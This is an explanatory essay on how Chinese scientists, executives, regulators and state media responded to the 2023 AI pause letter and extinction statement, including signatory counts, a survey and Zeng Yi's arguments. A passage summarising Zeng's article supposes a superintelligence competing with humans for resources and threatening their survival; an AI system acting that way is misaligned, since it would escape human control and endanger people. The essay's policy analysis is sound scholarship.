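# Chinese scientists and the AI risk letters of 2023

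## The two letters and the state of Chinese AI in spring 2023

Two open letters about extreme risks from artificial intelligence appeared in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a think tank with staff in the United States and Europe, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that grouped the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Most of the well-known signatories worked in North America or Europe. A few worked in China, and some of them later joined the computer scientist Andrew Yao in founding the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023.

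The Chinese names on the letters attracted interest partly because outsiders had little other evidence of Chinese views on AI risk. Sheehan (2024), of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, recalled in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that for most of the previous five years it had been unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared Western worries about extreme risks.

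### The texts and their signatures

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the pause letter for short, calls on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that the American company OpenAI had released a week earlier. It says the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories cannot arrange one quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that follows them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also calls on policymakers to introduce new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI and public funding for safety research, among other measures.

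The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) narrowed the demand nine days after the letter's date of 22 March. The institute said that it did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market, and that the pause would affect only a very small group of developers. It conceded that "more powerful than GPT-4" had no agreed meaning and suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a measure. It answered the objection that other countries would use the pause to catch up by saying that six months was too short.

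The extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is much shorter. It reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The center says it kept the statement short because experts find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text would let each of them see how many others take those risks seriously.

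The hosts also collected names differently. Anyone could sign the pause letter through a form on the institute's website. Someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and people added names "incorrectly and maliciously", as the Future of Life Institute admitted. It then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March; by 5 May the Future of Life Institute had 27,565, and the total has since passed 31,000. A Chinese name far down such a list is weak evidence of anything. The Center for AI Safety released its statement on 30 May and confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The same release lists "AI professors from Chinese universities" among the notable signatories, so the organizers evidently thought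 their presence mattered.

A signature on one text does not imply agreement with the other, because someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still think a six-month halt useless, unenforceable or bad for their own side. The pause letter calls for a specific action, while the extinction statement only ranks a risk and names no policy, probability or date. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the statement in May, but none of them appears on the institute's 5 May list of the pause letter's prominent signatories. A pause would have halted work at their own companies.

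Signing the pause letter also doesn't show that a person worried about losing control of civilization. The letter raises that risk alongside propaganda and the automation of jobs, and someone who cared only about the last two could sign it in good conscience. The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with a few AI experts and heads of nonprofits. The other signatories first saw it when asked to sign, and the institute acknowledged that not all of them agreed with every part.

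### Risk, control and *anquan*

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. The extinction statement concerns only extinction. Catastrophic risk is a wider term for harm on the scale of whole societies, which people might survive. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, give as examples AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over advanced systems. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Both loss of control and deliberate misuse could lead to catastrophe or extinction. Discussion of both usually focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

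A track-two dialogue is a set of talks between experts of different countries who do not negotiate for their governments. The idea of holding one on AI between China and the United States is older than either letter. Tse (2019), in *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI*, listed it as a topic for further work at a conference in January 2019. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that matches people across nearly all mental tasks.)

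The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) causes more confusion than any of these terms, because it means both "safety" and "security". Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) explains that safety concerns human control over AI, while security includes protecting systems from hackers and policing content. A Chinese document about "AI *anquan*" may therefore deal with censorship, control of advanced systems, or both.

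Later documents show how widely the meaning of *anquan* ranges. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released standards for AI *anquan*. Developers must compile at least 2,000 test questions and update them monthly, according to the China Media Project (2025), and the first of the 31 risks to test for is violation of "core socialist values". One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Yet Sheehan reports that a 2024 article in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, used the same vocabulary to call for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. Some documents cover both information content and loss of control, including a framework that China's most influential AI standards body released in September 2025, according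 to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

Analysts disagree about how much this should reassure foreigners. The China Media Project warns of an "imagined convergence" and argues that political control comes first whenever Chinese companies commit to AI safety. That is a serious objection to taking the pledges and standards at face value. It applies less to the letters, because their Chinese signatories signed English texts and the word "extinction" has no second meaning related to censorship.

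### A race to catch up, and rules for chatbots

Chinese companies spent the spring of 2023 trying to compete with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched in late 2022. Baidu, the search company, unveiled its Ernie Bot on 16 March, six days before the date on the pause letter. Alibaba opened registration for its model, Tongyi Qianwen, on 7 April, and SenseTime showed a chatbot three days later, according to Dunya News' *Chinese firms working on ChatGPT-style AI technology*. On 11 April Alibaba announced plans to build its model into all its services. Gordon (2023) reported that day that the rush had led state media to warn investors of a "valuation bubble".

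These companies were behind their American competitors. As late as January 2024, Sixth Tone reported as progress that the best Chinese models had passed GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4, on a Chinese ranking. In March 2023, Chinese companies probably could not train a model above the pause letter's threshold, so a six-month halt would have stopped American laboratories first. Chinese companies would still have had to accept a limit just above the level they were trying to reach.

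The government had a different worry. Also on 11 April, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is a full translation. Under the draft, generated content had to reflect the "Socialist Core Values" and contain nothing that might subvert state power or harm national unity. It also had to be "true and accurate", which no language model could guarantee. Companies had to submit a security assessment before opening a service to the public, take responsibility for the legality of their training data, and collect users' real identities. If a model produced forbidden content, its provider had three months to retrain it to prevent a repeat. Fines could reach 100,000 yuan, about 14,000 US dollars. None of the 21 articles limits how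 capable a model may be or addresses the possibility of people losing control of one.

The final version, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued on 10 July, was softer, though it kept the socialist values. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) lists what was removed: the fines, the explicit real-name rule, and the provider's liability for where its training data came from. Instead of guaranteeing that the data were accurate, companies now had to take "effective measures" to improve them. The security assessment remained only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people, which may still include most public chatbots.

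Sun and Zeng compare the two versions in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* and attribute several changes to comments from industry and legal experts. Baidu and SenseTime were among the companies that commented. They also point to a new principle, "equal emphasis on development and security". Singer and colleagues think the softer text reflects the party's wish to revive growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns, and both explanations may well be right.

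One change bears directly on the pause letter, because its signatories wanted to halt training, which happens before the public sees any product. The April draft applied to research and development as well as to public services. The July version exempts organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Chinese regulators made this change between March and July, while Western scientists were asking governments to intervene in AI research.

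### Earlier words about control

Chinese officials had nonetheless used language that sounds similar to the letters'. In September 2021 an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for AI, including "Ensure that AI is always under human control" (translated in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, 2021). Sheehan calls this the first hint that concern about frontier AI had entered Chinese policy, but cautions that a single ministry issued the document and that it did not necessarily represent the leadership's views.

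Even that reading may be generous. The sentences just before the clause concern a person's right to refuse an AI service, to leave an interaction and to switch a system off. A drafter worried about pushy apps could have written them as easily as one worried about superintelligence. The norms also had no enforcement mechanism or penalties. They mattered later mainly because they put the phrase "human control" into an official text that scientists with wider worries could cite.

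Some scientists did have wider worries. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, published an essay on machines that might surpass the human brain. He was mostly hopeful, but added that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen", in the translation given by *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. In 2019 Tse quoted Zhou Zhihua, a leading Chinese machine learning researcher, who advised serious scientists not to touch "strong AI" because its arrival would probably bring humanity's greatest crisis of survival. Tse also quoted the philosopher Zhao Tingyang on a possible "irreversible end of humanity". ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, had already introduced Zhao's essay on superintelligence to English readers.

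The most substantial text was a 2021 paper on the risks of AGI and possible countermeasures, which Huang wrote with Gao Wen, the director of a major laboratory, and others. They argued that a system able to improve itself could set off an "intelligence explosion", and that without sufficient precautions the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". The argument was familiar in the West but notable coming from Gao, whom Sheehan describes as the only scientist to have led the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, in a study session on AI. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* faults the paper for muddled concepts, including a proposal to instil human values through evolutionary algorithms, which the paper then calls extremely difficult.

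It is hard to tell how common such views were. Tse quoted only a handful of eminent people, and he chose the quotations to persuade an audience that cooperation with China was possible. According to Sheehan, extreme risks were "on the margins" of Chinese technical and policy debate until ChatGPT appeared. The signatures of 2023 had precedents but did not come from a broad movement.

### Six people

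The posts held by the people involved matter because academics sit on China's advisory bodies and often have more say in AI policy than company executives do. Sheehan stresses this contrast with the United States.

Zeng Yi, who signed both letters, is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he directs a laboratory for brain-inspired AI. He also sits on the national expert committee that produced the 2021 norms. Zhang Ya-Qin, who signed the extinction statement, is a former president of Baidu and dean of the Institute for AI Industry Research at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

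Andrew Yao, also at Tsinghua, won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and returned to China in 2004 after thirty years at American universities. He heads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, and graduates of his selective undergraduate class have founded leading AI companies. His colleague Xue Lan studies technology policy and directs the university's Institute for AI International Governance. Xue is the closest of the six to the state. He chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms, and Singer and colleagues describe him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

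Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist and former technology executive, chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2023. The academy, a state-backed laboratory, was among the first in China to build large language models. In June 2023 it hosted a full day of talks on frontier AI safety with Chinese and Western scientists.

Unlike the others, Brian Tse, who wrote the 2019 slides, is neither a senior scientist nor an official adviser in China. He founded and runs Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, and is a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to the Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Concordia AI states in the first issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, that it has no affiliation with, or funding from, any government or political group.

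## How China received the call for a six-month pause

Zeng Yi is the best-known person in China to have signed the 2023 pause letter, and he defended his signature in a Shanghai newspaper that May. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a report by MIRI, an American nonprofit that works on AI risk, lists his signature.

Four other signatories spoke to the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, in early April. Communications Today's reprint, *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*, includes their remarks in full. Zhang Yizhe, an associate professor at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, hoped for a better system to coordinate the development of language models across big companies. He did not agree with everything in the letter, but expected larger models to put many people out of work. Zhao Yaxiong, who runs the software start-up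 Tricorder Observability, thought it was a dangerous sign that people had begun to let ChatGPT grade research papers. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, talked mostly about students, whom the university was asking to stay off ChatGPT for a semester while it worked out how to handle homework and assessment. Chen Yongli, the founder of a start-up called Edgenesis, warned only that people should not take ChatGPT's power lightly.

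Cai Hengjin, a professor at Wuhan University's institute for AI research, expressed the plainest fear of losing control of AI. He believed people had "a couple of years" left and said they could not simply pray for a smarter AI to keep its compassion for humans. He proposed that humans evolve alongside AI in the metaverse and "coach it to be good", a different remedy from a halt in training. The article implies but does not state that Cai signed the letter, which leaves five confirmed signatories. There were certainly more, but nobody seems to have published a reliable count.

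Forged signatures are one reason to be cautious about using the list of signatories as evidence of who supported the letter. One early entry was in the name of Xi Jinping, China's president, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, which also mentions false entries for Sam Altman and for Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Gorrell, of the American publication Pirate Wires, that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake and that the institute had removed them. Altman's name then appeared a second time. Aguirre's reply did not mention Xi, but Vice's report is plausible because the list was loosely run at first. The institute soon stopped displaying new names until it could check them. For less famous people, an interview in which they explain why they signed is better evidence than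 the list.

### Executives against, columnists in favour

Chinese companies responded within a day. The letter came out during the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference on the island of Hainan, and China Daily (2023), a state-run English-language newspaper, collected reactions there on 30 March. Du Lan, a senior vice-president of the technology company iFlytek, did not want work on GPT-4 and similar systems to stop or slow down, and doubted that anyone could reverse such an advance, but called for more effort to make AI "safe, controllable". Shen Dou, an executive vice-president of Baidu, advised Chinese companies to act as soon as possible instead of thinking too much. Both executives' companies were building competitors to ChatGPT. Justin Yifu Lin, an economist at Peking University, had no such stake, but he also advised people to embrace the change, even if it left fewer jobs.

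Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, was blunter, writing on the social network Weibo that not developing such models would be the biggest security risk of all (Liu, 2023, *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry*). He was presumably using the word *anquan*, and he meant the security of a country that falls behind in productivity. He estimated that Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4 and concluded that it was too early for them to worry about the risks.

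That conclusion doesn't follow. A two-year lag might be a good time to prepare safeguards, and an American system that went wrong could harm China however far behind Chinese companies were. Zhou's estimate also weakens the commercial case against the letter, since companies that far behind would have lost little from a six-month halt.

Some state newspapers took the opposite side. On 3 April, China Daily's unsigned column *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) called for a halt to giant AI systems as "the only way" to keep high technology from becoming uncontrollable. Ten days later, Gong (2023) took a milder position in *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity*, published in the science ministry's newspaper, *Science and Technology Daily*. Gong judged the letter imperfect but correct in spirit and asked for more attention to laws and regulation "before it's too late".

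These columns do not establish the government's position, because both appeared in English and relied heavily on the letter itself or on Western reporting. Gong's verdict closely follows a remark by Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who had signed the letter, that it "isn't perfect, but the spirit is right". Other state media quoted critics. On 2 April the international channel CGTN (2023) published a story, based on Reuters reporting, in which a researcher whose work the letter cited called it "pretty rich" for Elon Musk to sign.

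Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University, treated the letter as language practice. Its *专家呼吁暂停人工智能开发* (2023) ("Experts call for a pause in AI development") is a bilingual glossary of phrases from foreign news stories, such as "pump the brakes" and "moratorium". The short introduction predicts that it will be very hard to persuade the wider technology community to accept a pause, and that governments are unlikely to act quickly. Four days later the Cyberspace Administration published its draft rules on generative AI, so the second prediction was wrong in China, at least for chatbots, although no government imposed the pause.

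### A questionnaire from Zeng's centres

Zeng wanted to know what other people in China thought. He directed or worked with two research centres, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, and within a week of the letter's release they had put an anonymous questionnaire online. By 4 April, 566 people from most of China's provinces had filled it in. CLAI and CAIEG's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”*, with Zeng as the first of its four authors, gives the results as percentages. Converted into people, the answers on the pause look like this:

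| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pause systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
| Pause all research on large models for six months | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| A pause would not be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
| Unexplained | 6.89% | 39 |

The 39 people may have skipped the question or chosen an option like "don't know", but the authors do not account for them.

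The letter's actual demand had 173 opponents and 155 supporters. Zeng and his co-authors put supporters slightly ahead, 187 to 173, by adding the 32 people who wanted to pause all large models. That seems fair, since anyone who would pause all large models would presumably also pause the most powerful ones. Even so, 340 of the 566 people, or 60%, either opposed a pause or expected one to achieve nothing.

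People who worked on large models were more hostile to the pause than the rest, although the paper describes the relevant figure, 45.71%, in two ways. One passage gives it as the share of opponents who worked on large models, and another as the share of large-model practitioners who opposed the pause. The second description fits the arithmetic better, because 32 out of 70 people is 45.71%, while no whole number out of the 173 opponents gives that figure (79 would be 45.66%). A group of 70 also fits the 81.43% of practitioners who wanted mandatory rules, which would be 57 people. Under the first description, people with a professional stake would make up almost half of the opposition, rather than 32 of 173, which is less than a fifth.

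Support for regulation was far broader. Of the respondents, 90.81% (514 people) agreed that an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large model used in social services, including 143 of the 173 who opposed a pause. But the question was easy to agree with because it left out what the framework would require and who would pay for it. It also concerned models in use, whereas the pause letter concerned training, so a respondent could want strict rules for chatbots but no limit on how powerful a model a laboratory may build.

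In written comments, supporters of a pause mentioned opaque models, misuse, unemployment, weak regulation and the enslavement or destruction of humanity. Some opponents thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, some called a pause impossible or "just a show", and others thought large models were too overrated to worry about. A few objected to China's heavy investment in them.

Most respondents who supported some kind of pause were optimistic about AI. About 86% of all respondents expected continued work on large models to be good for society, and only 79 people did not. Even if all 79 supported a pause, at least 108 of its 187 supporters were optimists.

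These results do not measure Chinese opinion in general, because respondents chose to take part, the paper does not explain how they were found, and 92% had already heard of "giant AI models". Some groups were probably tiny. The 15.38% of respondents in health care, biology and neuroscience who expected to be harmed personally could be two people out of thirteen. Another opinion is attributed to 0.15% of participants, which is less than one person. The lead author had signed the letter, and people who follow an AI ethics centre may well be more cautious than average. If so, even the one-third support for a pause is probably inflated.

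### Zeng Yi and Liang Zheng in *Wenhui Bao*

On 12 May the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* gave most of a page to the dangers of AI. In *对话曾毅* ("A conversation with Zeng Yi"), the reporter Shen (2023) asked Zeng why he considered a pause necessary. Zeng argued mainly that generative AI was developing so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. He said companies were all rushing into large models, but few talked about how to prevent harm. In his view, people were not ready for the risks and had begun using the technology too early and too aggressively, so they should stop for a while to think and deal with some of the problems first.

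Zeng did not expect six months to be enough, but he called it worth trying and better than no preparation. He also said the potential threat from AI was as important as climate change and possibly more urgent. The extinction statement made a similar comparison later that month.

Yet Zeng said almost nothing about superintelligence in the interview. He described current AI as an information-processing tool that only looks intelligent and has no real understanding. He worried that people were using it to replace human decisions, although a tool cannot bear responsibility for them, and that convincing fakes would destroy social trust. When Shen asked whether humans could keep AI as a tool forever, Zeng replied that they had no choice but to try, through safety frameworks, testing, careful deployment and law. The reasons he gave publicly in May for a pause did not depend on machines ever outsmarting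 people. He addressed existential risk more directly in an article in June.

Liang Zheng, deputy dean of Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua, was calmer. In Shen's longer article on the same page, he described the problem as a "Collingridge dilemma", in which regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects before it exists, and by the time they can see them, acting is often too late or too expensive. Liang thought people had escaped this dilemma many times by adjusting as they went. Manufacturers fitted cars with brakes before selling them in large numbers, and engineers were still adding airbags a century after the car's invention. He considered the response to generative AI reasonably prompt, and praised the April draft rules for requiring reliable training data, disclosure of AI-generated content and liability for harm. He wanted strict control in high-risk fields and little more than labelling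 in office work and entertainment.

Like Zeng, Liang thought that large models were far from real intelligence, comparing them to the outer layer of a sphere, and both men favoured rules that adapt quickly. They differed over whether regulators could keep up without a halt. Liang admitted that AI was moving "too fast" compared with earlier technologies, which is the weak point of his analogy, because gradual repair works if early accidents are small enough to learn from. Zeng's case is also incomplete, because he did not explain how anyone would enforce a pause or what would have to be in place before training resumed.

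Shen's article gave an unusual account of the letter. It said the signatories feared that AI would dissolve the meaning of human existence and break up social relationships, not that it would soon surpass human intelligence. The letter does raise questions about fulfilling jobs, but also about nonhuman minds that might "outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Readers who knew the letter only from this article would have missed much of the reason for the threshold at GPT-4.

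Chinese readers could find the stronger argument in *Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused* (2023), a short item published that month by Liang's own institute, the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the letter and sits on the institute's academic committee, recalled that when he asked Microsoft whether its system had goals of its own, the company had no idea.

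### Was it a way to catch up?

In the United States, opponents of the pause brought up China on the first day. The Center for Data Innovation, a group backed by Google and other technology companies, warned against "allowing China to gain an advantage", according to ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023). A week later Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, rejected the pause because it would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). He preferred to bring everyone together quickly to discuss guardrails, the South China Morning Post reported.

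The Indian news site Firstpost questioned why Chinese scientists supported the pause. In *Halting AI*, Das (2023) argued that they shared an "ulterior motive" with Musk, who trailed OpenAI and wanted time to build a rival. According to Das, American chip restrictions made it extremely difficult for China to surpass GPT-4, so a halt would suit it.

Das offers no evidence about any signatory. Das repeats the Hong Kong newspaper's interviews, in which people talk about security, jobs and homework, and then infers a motive from the country they work in. This theory also fits poorly with how the people with the most to gain from an American halt behaved. Executives at Baidu, iFlytek and Qihoo 360 spoke against a pause, and in the survey, people who worked on large models opposed it more often than respondents as a whole. This isn't conclusive, because they might have disliked a limit on their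 own work while quietly welcoming one on OpenAI's, but it does make a coordinated effort to slow the Americans look unlikely.

Schmidt's point is harder to dismiss, because a pause could have helped Chinese companies whatever the signatories wanted. If Zhou's estimate of a two-year lag was right and Chinese companies kept up their pace, six months would have closed about a quarter of the gap. The Future of Life Institute was probably right that this was too short for anyone to catch up. But the letter asked for *at least* six months, and Zeng thought six would not be enough. A longer pause would have reduced the American lead further, until Chinese companies reached the threshold and had to stop too. Whether they would have stopped depended on verification, which the letter demanded without explaining how it would work.

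The Cyberspace Administration's draft rules supported the case for a pause. In *China's strict new limits for generative A.I. chatbots*, Meyer (2023) pointed out that China was now restraining its own companies, and that shares of Baidu, Alibaba and SenseTime fell on the day of the announcement. Given these rules and the restrictions on chips, he doubted that the threat from China was a solid argument against "taking a breather" elsewhere.

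Meyer was right that Beijing was willing to put political control ahead of speed. But the draft set no limit on how powerful a model could become, and the July exemption for models not offered to the public weakened his argument further.

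## Who in China signed the extinction statement, and why

The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 did not call for a pause, so the dispute over who would gain from one did not apply. Still, few people in China signed it. On 31 May, the Center for AI Safety's list had about 376 names, of whom four (about 1%) worked in mainland China: Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Brian Tse and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua University.

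### Counting the signatures

Later versions of the list have more names from China, or at least from Chinese companies.

| Signatory | Post given on the list | On the list by |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean, Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua University | 31 May 2023 |
| Zeng Yi | Professor, Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 31 May 2023 |
| Zhan Xianyuan | Assistant professor, Tsinghua University | 31 May 2023 |
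| Brian Tse | Chief executive, Concordia AI | 31 May 2023 |
| Zhang Jianyi | Professor, Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute | 2024 |
| Alvin Wang Graylin | China president, HTC (a Taiwanese electronics company) | 2024 |
| Qin Hongwei | Research director, SenseTime | 2024 |
| Zhang Hongyi | Research scientist, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) | 2024 |

Zhang Hongyi's entry gives no country, and ByteDance also employs researchers abroad.

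Published counts of Chinese signatories differ. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, found three Chinese experts among more than 370 signatories. It left out Tse, who is not a scientist and whose name is far down the list. Including Hong Kong would raise the early total from four to six, because two philosophers at universities there also signed. Counting by family name would add many people who worked at American universities, so the total would be a poor guide to opinion in China.

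The top of the list gave a different impression, with people from China making up three of the first 13 names. The Center for AI Safety did not sort the names alphabetically, and it put Zhang Ya-Qin seventh, Zeng twelfth and Zhan thirteenth. The "AI professors from Chinese universities" mentioned in its press release were apparently Zhang and Zhan, both from Tsinghua, and perhaps Zeng, whose institute belongs to the Academy of Sciences.

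Andrew Yao was not an early signatory. The press release lists three Turing Award winners who signed, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Martin Hellman, but not Yao, who has also won the award. He is also missing from the 31 May list of signatories, as are Xue Lan and Zhang Hongjiang.

No Chinese company had anyone on that first list, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft all had executives on it. Employees of SenseTime and ByteDance signed later, but they held research posts. Commercial interest does not explain the absence of Chinese executives well, because the statement required nothing of its signatories, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed it while competing to build better models. Perhaps the center knew few Chinese executives. Those executives also had a reason to be careful, since the Cyberspace Administration was still deciding how strictly to regulate their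 chatbots. None of them seems to have explained their absence in public.

### Zeng's argument in the *Global Times*

Zeng did explain himself. On 4 June the state-run *Global Times* published an article of his under the headline "Global AI regulations needed urgently to ensure future human safety". His institute's website carries it as Zeng's *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023). The argument runs roughly as follows:

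1. Pandemics, nuclear war and AI have something in common. People cannot predict them accurately, they affect everyone, and they can kill on a large scale.
2. In the long term, a superintelligence might see people as people see ants. Many believe that it would compete with them for resources and might threaten their survival.
3. AI today only processes information. It does not understand what humans, life or death are, so it makes mistakes that nobody foresees. It could threaten human survival without "realizing" it, and people might not notice in time.
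4. AI can also exploit human weaknesses by feeding hostility, prejudice and misunderstanding, and people can misuse it, for example in autonomous weapons.
5. The short-term danger is more pressing, because people who start work now may still be able to deal with the long-term one.
6. Developers should therefore test their systems under extreme conditions and release safety solutions, and all countries should join a Global AI Safety Committee.

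The comparison with ants is a weaker argument than it seems. People destroy ants' nests because they are in the way, rarely because they wish ants harm, so a gap in intelligence is dangerous only if the stronger side wants something that conflicts with the weaker side's survival. Zeng mentions competition for resources, but he attributes that view to "many" and does not argue for it.

He has also used the comparison to make a moral point. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes him asking why a superintelligence should be kind to humans if humans are not kind to other forms of life. This assumes such a system would judge people by their conduct, and it is hard to see why it would. MIRI dates a nearly identical version of the ants passage to an interview in March 2024, but Zeng had published it nine months earlier, within a week of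 the statement.

Zeng's worry about present-day AI is easier to believe, but it is harder to see how it would lead to extinction. For a mistake to kill everyone, the system would need control over something capable of doing so, people would have to fail to intervene, and the harm would have to reach even the most isolated communities. Zeng argues that people might notice too late and that networks can spread harm around the world, but he does not say what would kill everyone. Disinformation can ruin social trust without causing extinction. Autonomous weapons could kill enormous numbers of people, but a tool that understands nothing would have no reason of its own to seek out the survivors.

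AI could still set off some other danger, such as a nuclear war between countries it has helped to mislead, or someone could use it to design a pathogen, which the article does not mention. Whether anyone survived would then depend mostly on the weapon. The argument about today's AI therefore supports the claim of a catastrophic risk, but supports the claim of an existential one only indirectly. Zeng could reply that nobody can list in advance how an unpredictable system will fail. That is a good reason for testing, but it does not show that the failures would kill everyone.

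Zeng wrote that perhaps only a few people had signed, but that once a minority steps forward, the majority will eventually join in. He was also careful to present both letters as pro-development, and used the phrase "steady and healthy development" four times in a short article. Chinese officials use similar language, so he may have been writing partly for them.

### Zhang Ya-Qin's remarks

Zhang Ya-Qin does not seem to have explained his signature in public that spring. His other remarks are consistent with signing but do not explain why he did. In CGTN's *AI safety and responsibility above all else*, a short video from 19 May, he urged nations to put safety and responsibility ahead of all technical and industrial advances. Wasil and Durgin quote another of his 2023 remarks about AI, that every technology is like nuclear technology and that humankind might have done better not to discover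 uranium and radium. The extinction statement makes a similar comparison, but the quoted remark does not mention extinction.

On 8 June he hosted a discussion at Tsinghua on the impact and risks of AI, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023). His guests were Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, a computer scientist at Cambridge, who had both signed the statement.

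Later that month, at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Tianjin, Zhang was mostly enthusiastic. Tsinghua AIR's *AI时代要给创业者、科研人员、企业更多信心* (2023) ("The AI era should give entrepreneurs, researchers and companies more confidence") reports that he called ChatGPT the first software to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation. He compared large models to operating systems like Windows and welcomed the nearly one hundred generative AI companies that had appeared in China in about six months. He also said generative AI offered a path to AGI.

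Zhang and Zeng disagreed strongly on that last point, because Zeng saw no real intelligence in current systems. If Zhang thought AGI could grow out of ChatGPT, he may have signed because he expected very capable machines fairly soon, but this is a guess. Zhan Xianyuan does not seem to have given reasons either, while Tse had been collecting Chinese warnings about advanced AI since at least 2019.

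### Foreign news

Chinese-language readers could easily have thought the statement was purely Western. On 3 June, *Fortune*'s Chinese website ran a translation of an American article by Bove (2023), with the English original underneath. Bove names Altman, Hinton and Bengio but nobody from China, and reports some experts' complaint that talk of extinction distracts from misinformation and bias. The English text mentions China only as a competitor. Hinton told CNN that he had not signed the pause letter because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't."

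The Global Times quoted the statement in English a week later, in a report on a speech by Altman, and described it as a letter from hundreds of industry leaders. The newspaper had published Zeng's article days before.

There is no sign that any Chinese academic publicly rejected the statement's premise in those weeks. This is weak evidence of agreement, because few people bother to rebut a single sentence they read about as foreign news. Some people in China had already given reasons to doubt the premise when discussing the pause letter. Liang Zheng thought large models were far from real intelligence, and Zhou Hongyi thought it was too early for Chinese companies to worry.

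Wasil and Durgin conclude that an influential minority of Chinese scholars have voiced concern about existential risk. They searched specifically for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how large that minority is. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Peking University, quotes the extinction statement in its Chinese abstract to explain why alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, matters.

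### The Beijing conference in June

Ten days after the statement appeared, several of its best-known signatories, including Hinton, Altman, Tegmark and Stuart Russell, spoke at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Yann LeCun of Meta, whose leaders had not signed the statement, also spoke. Synced (2023) and the advance programme both give the dates as 9 and 10 June. According to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023), more than 200 scholars and practitioners took part, some of them online, and the conference focused particularly on risks and ethics.

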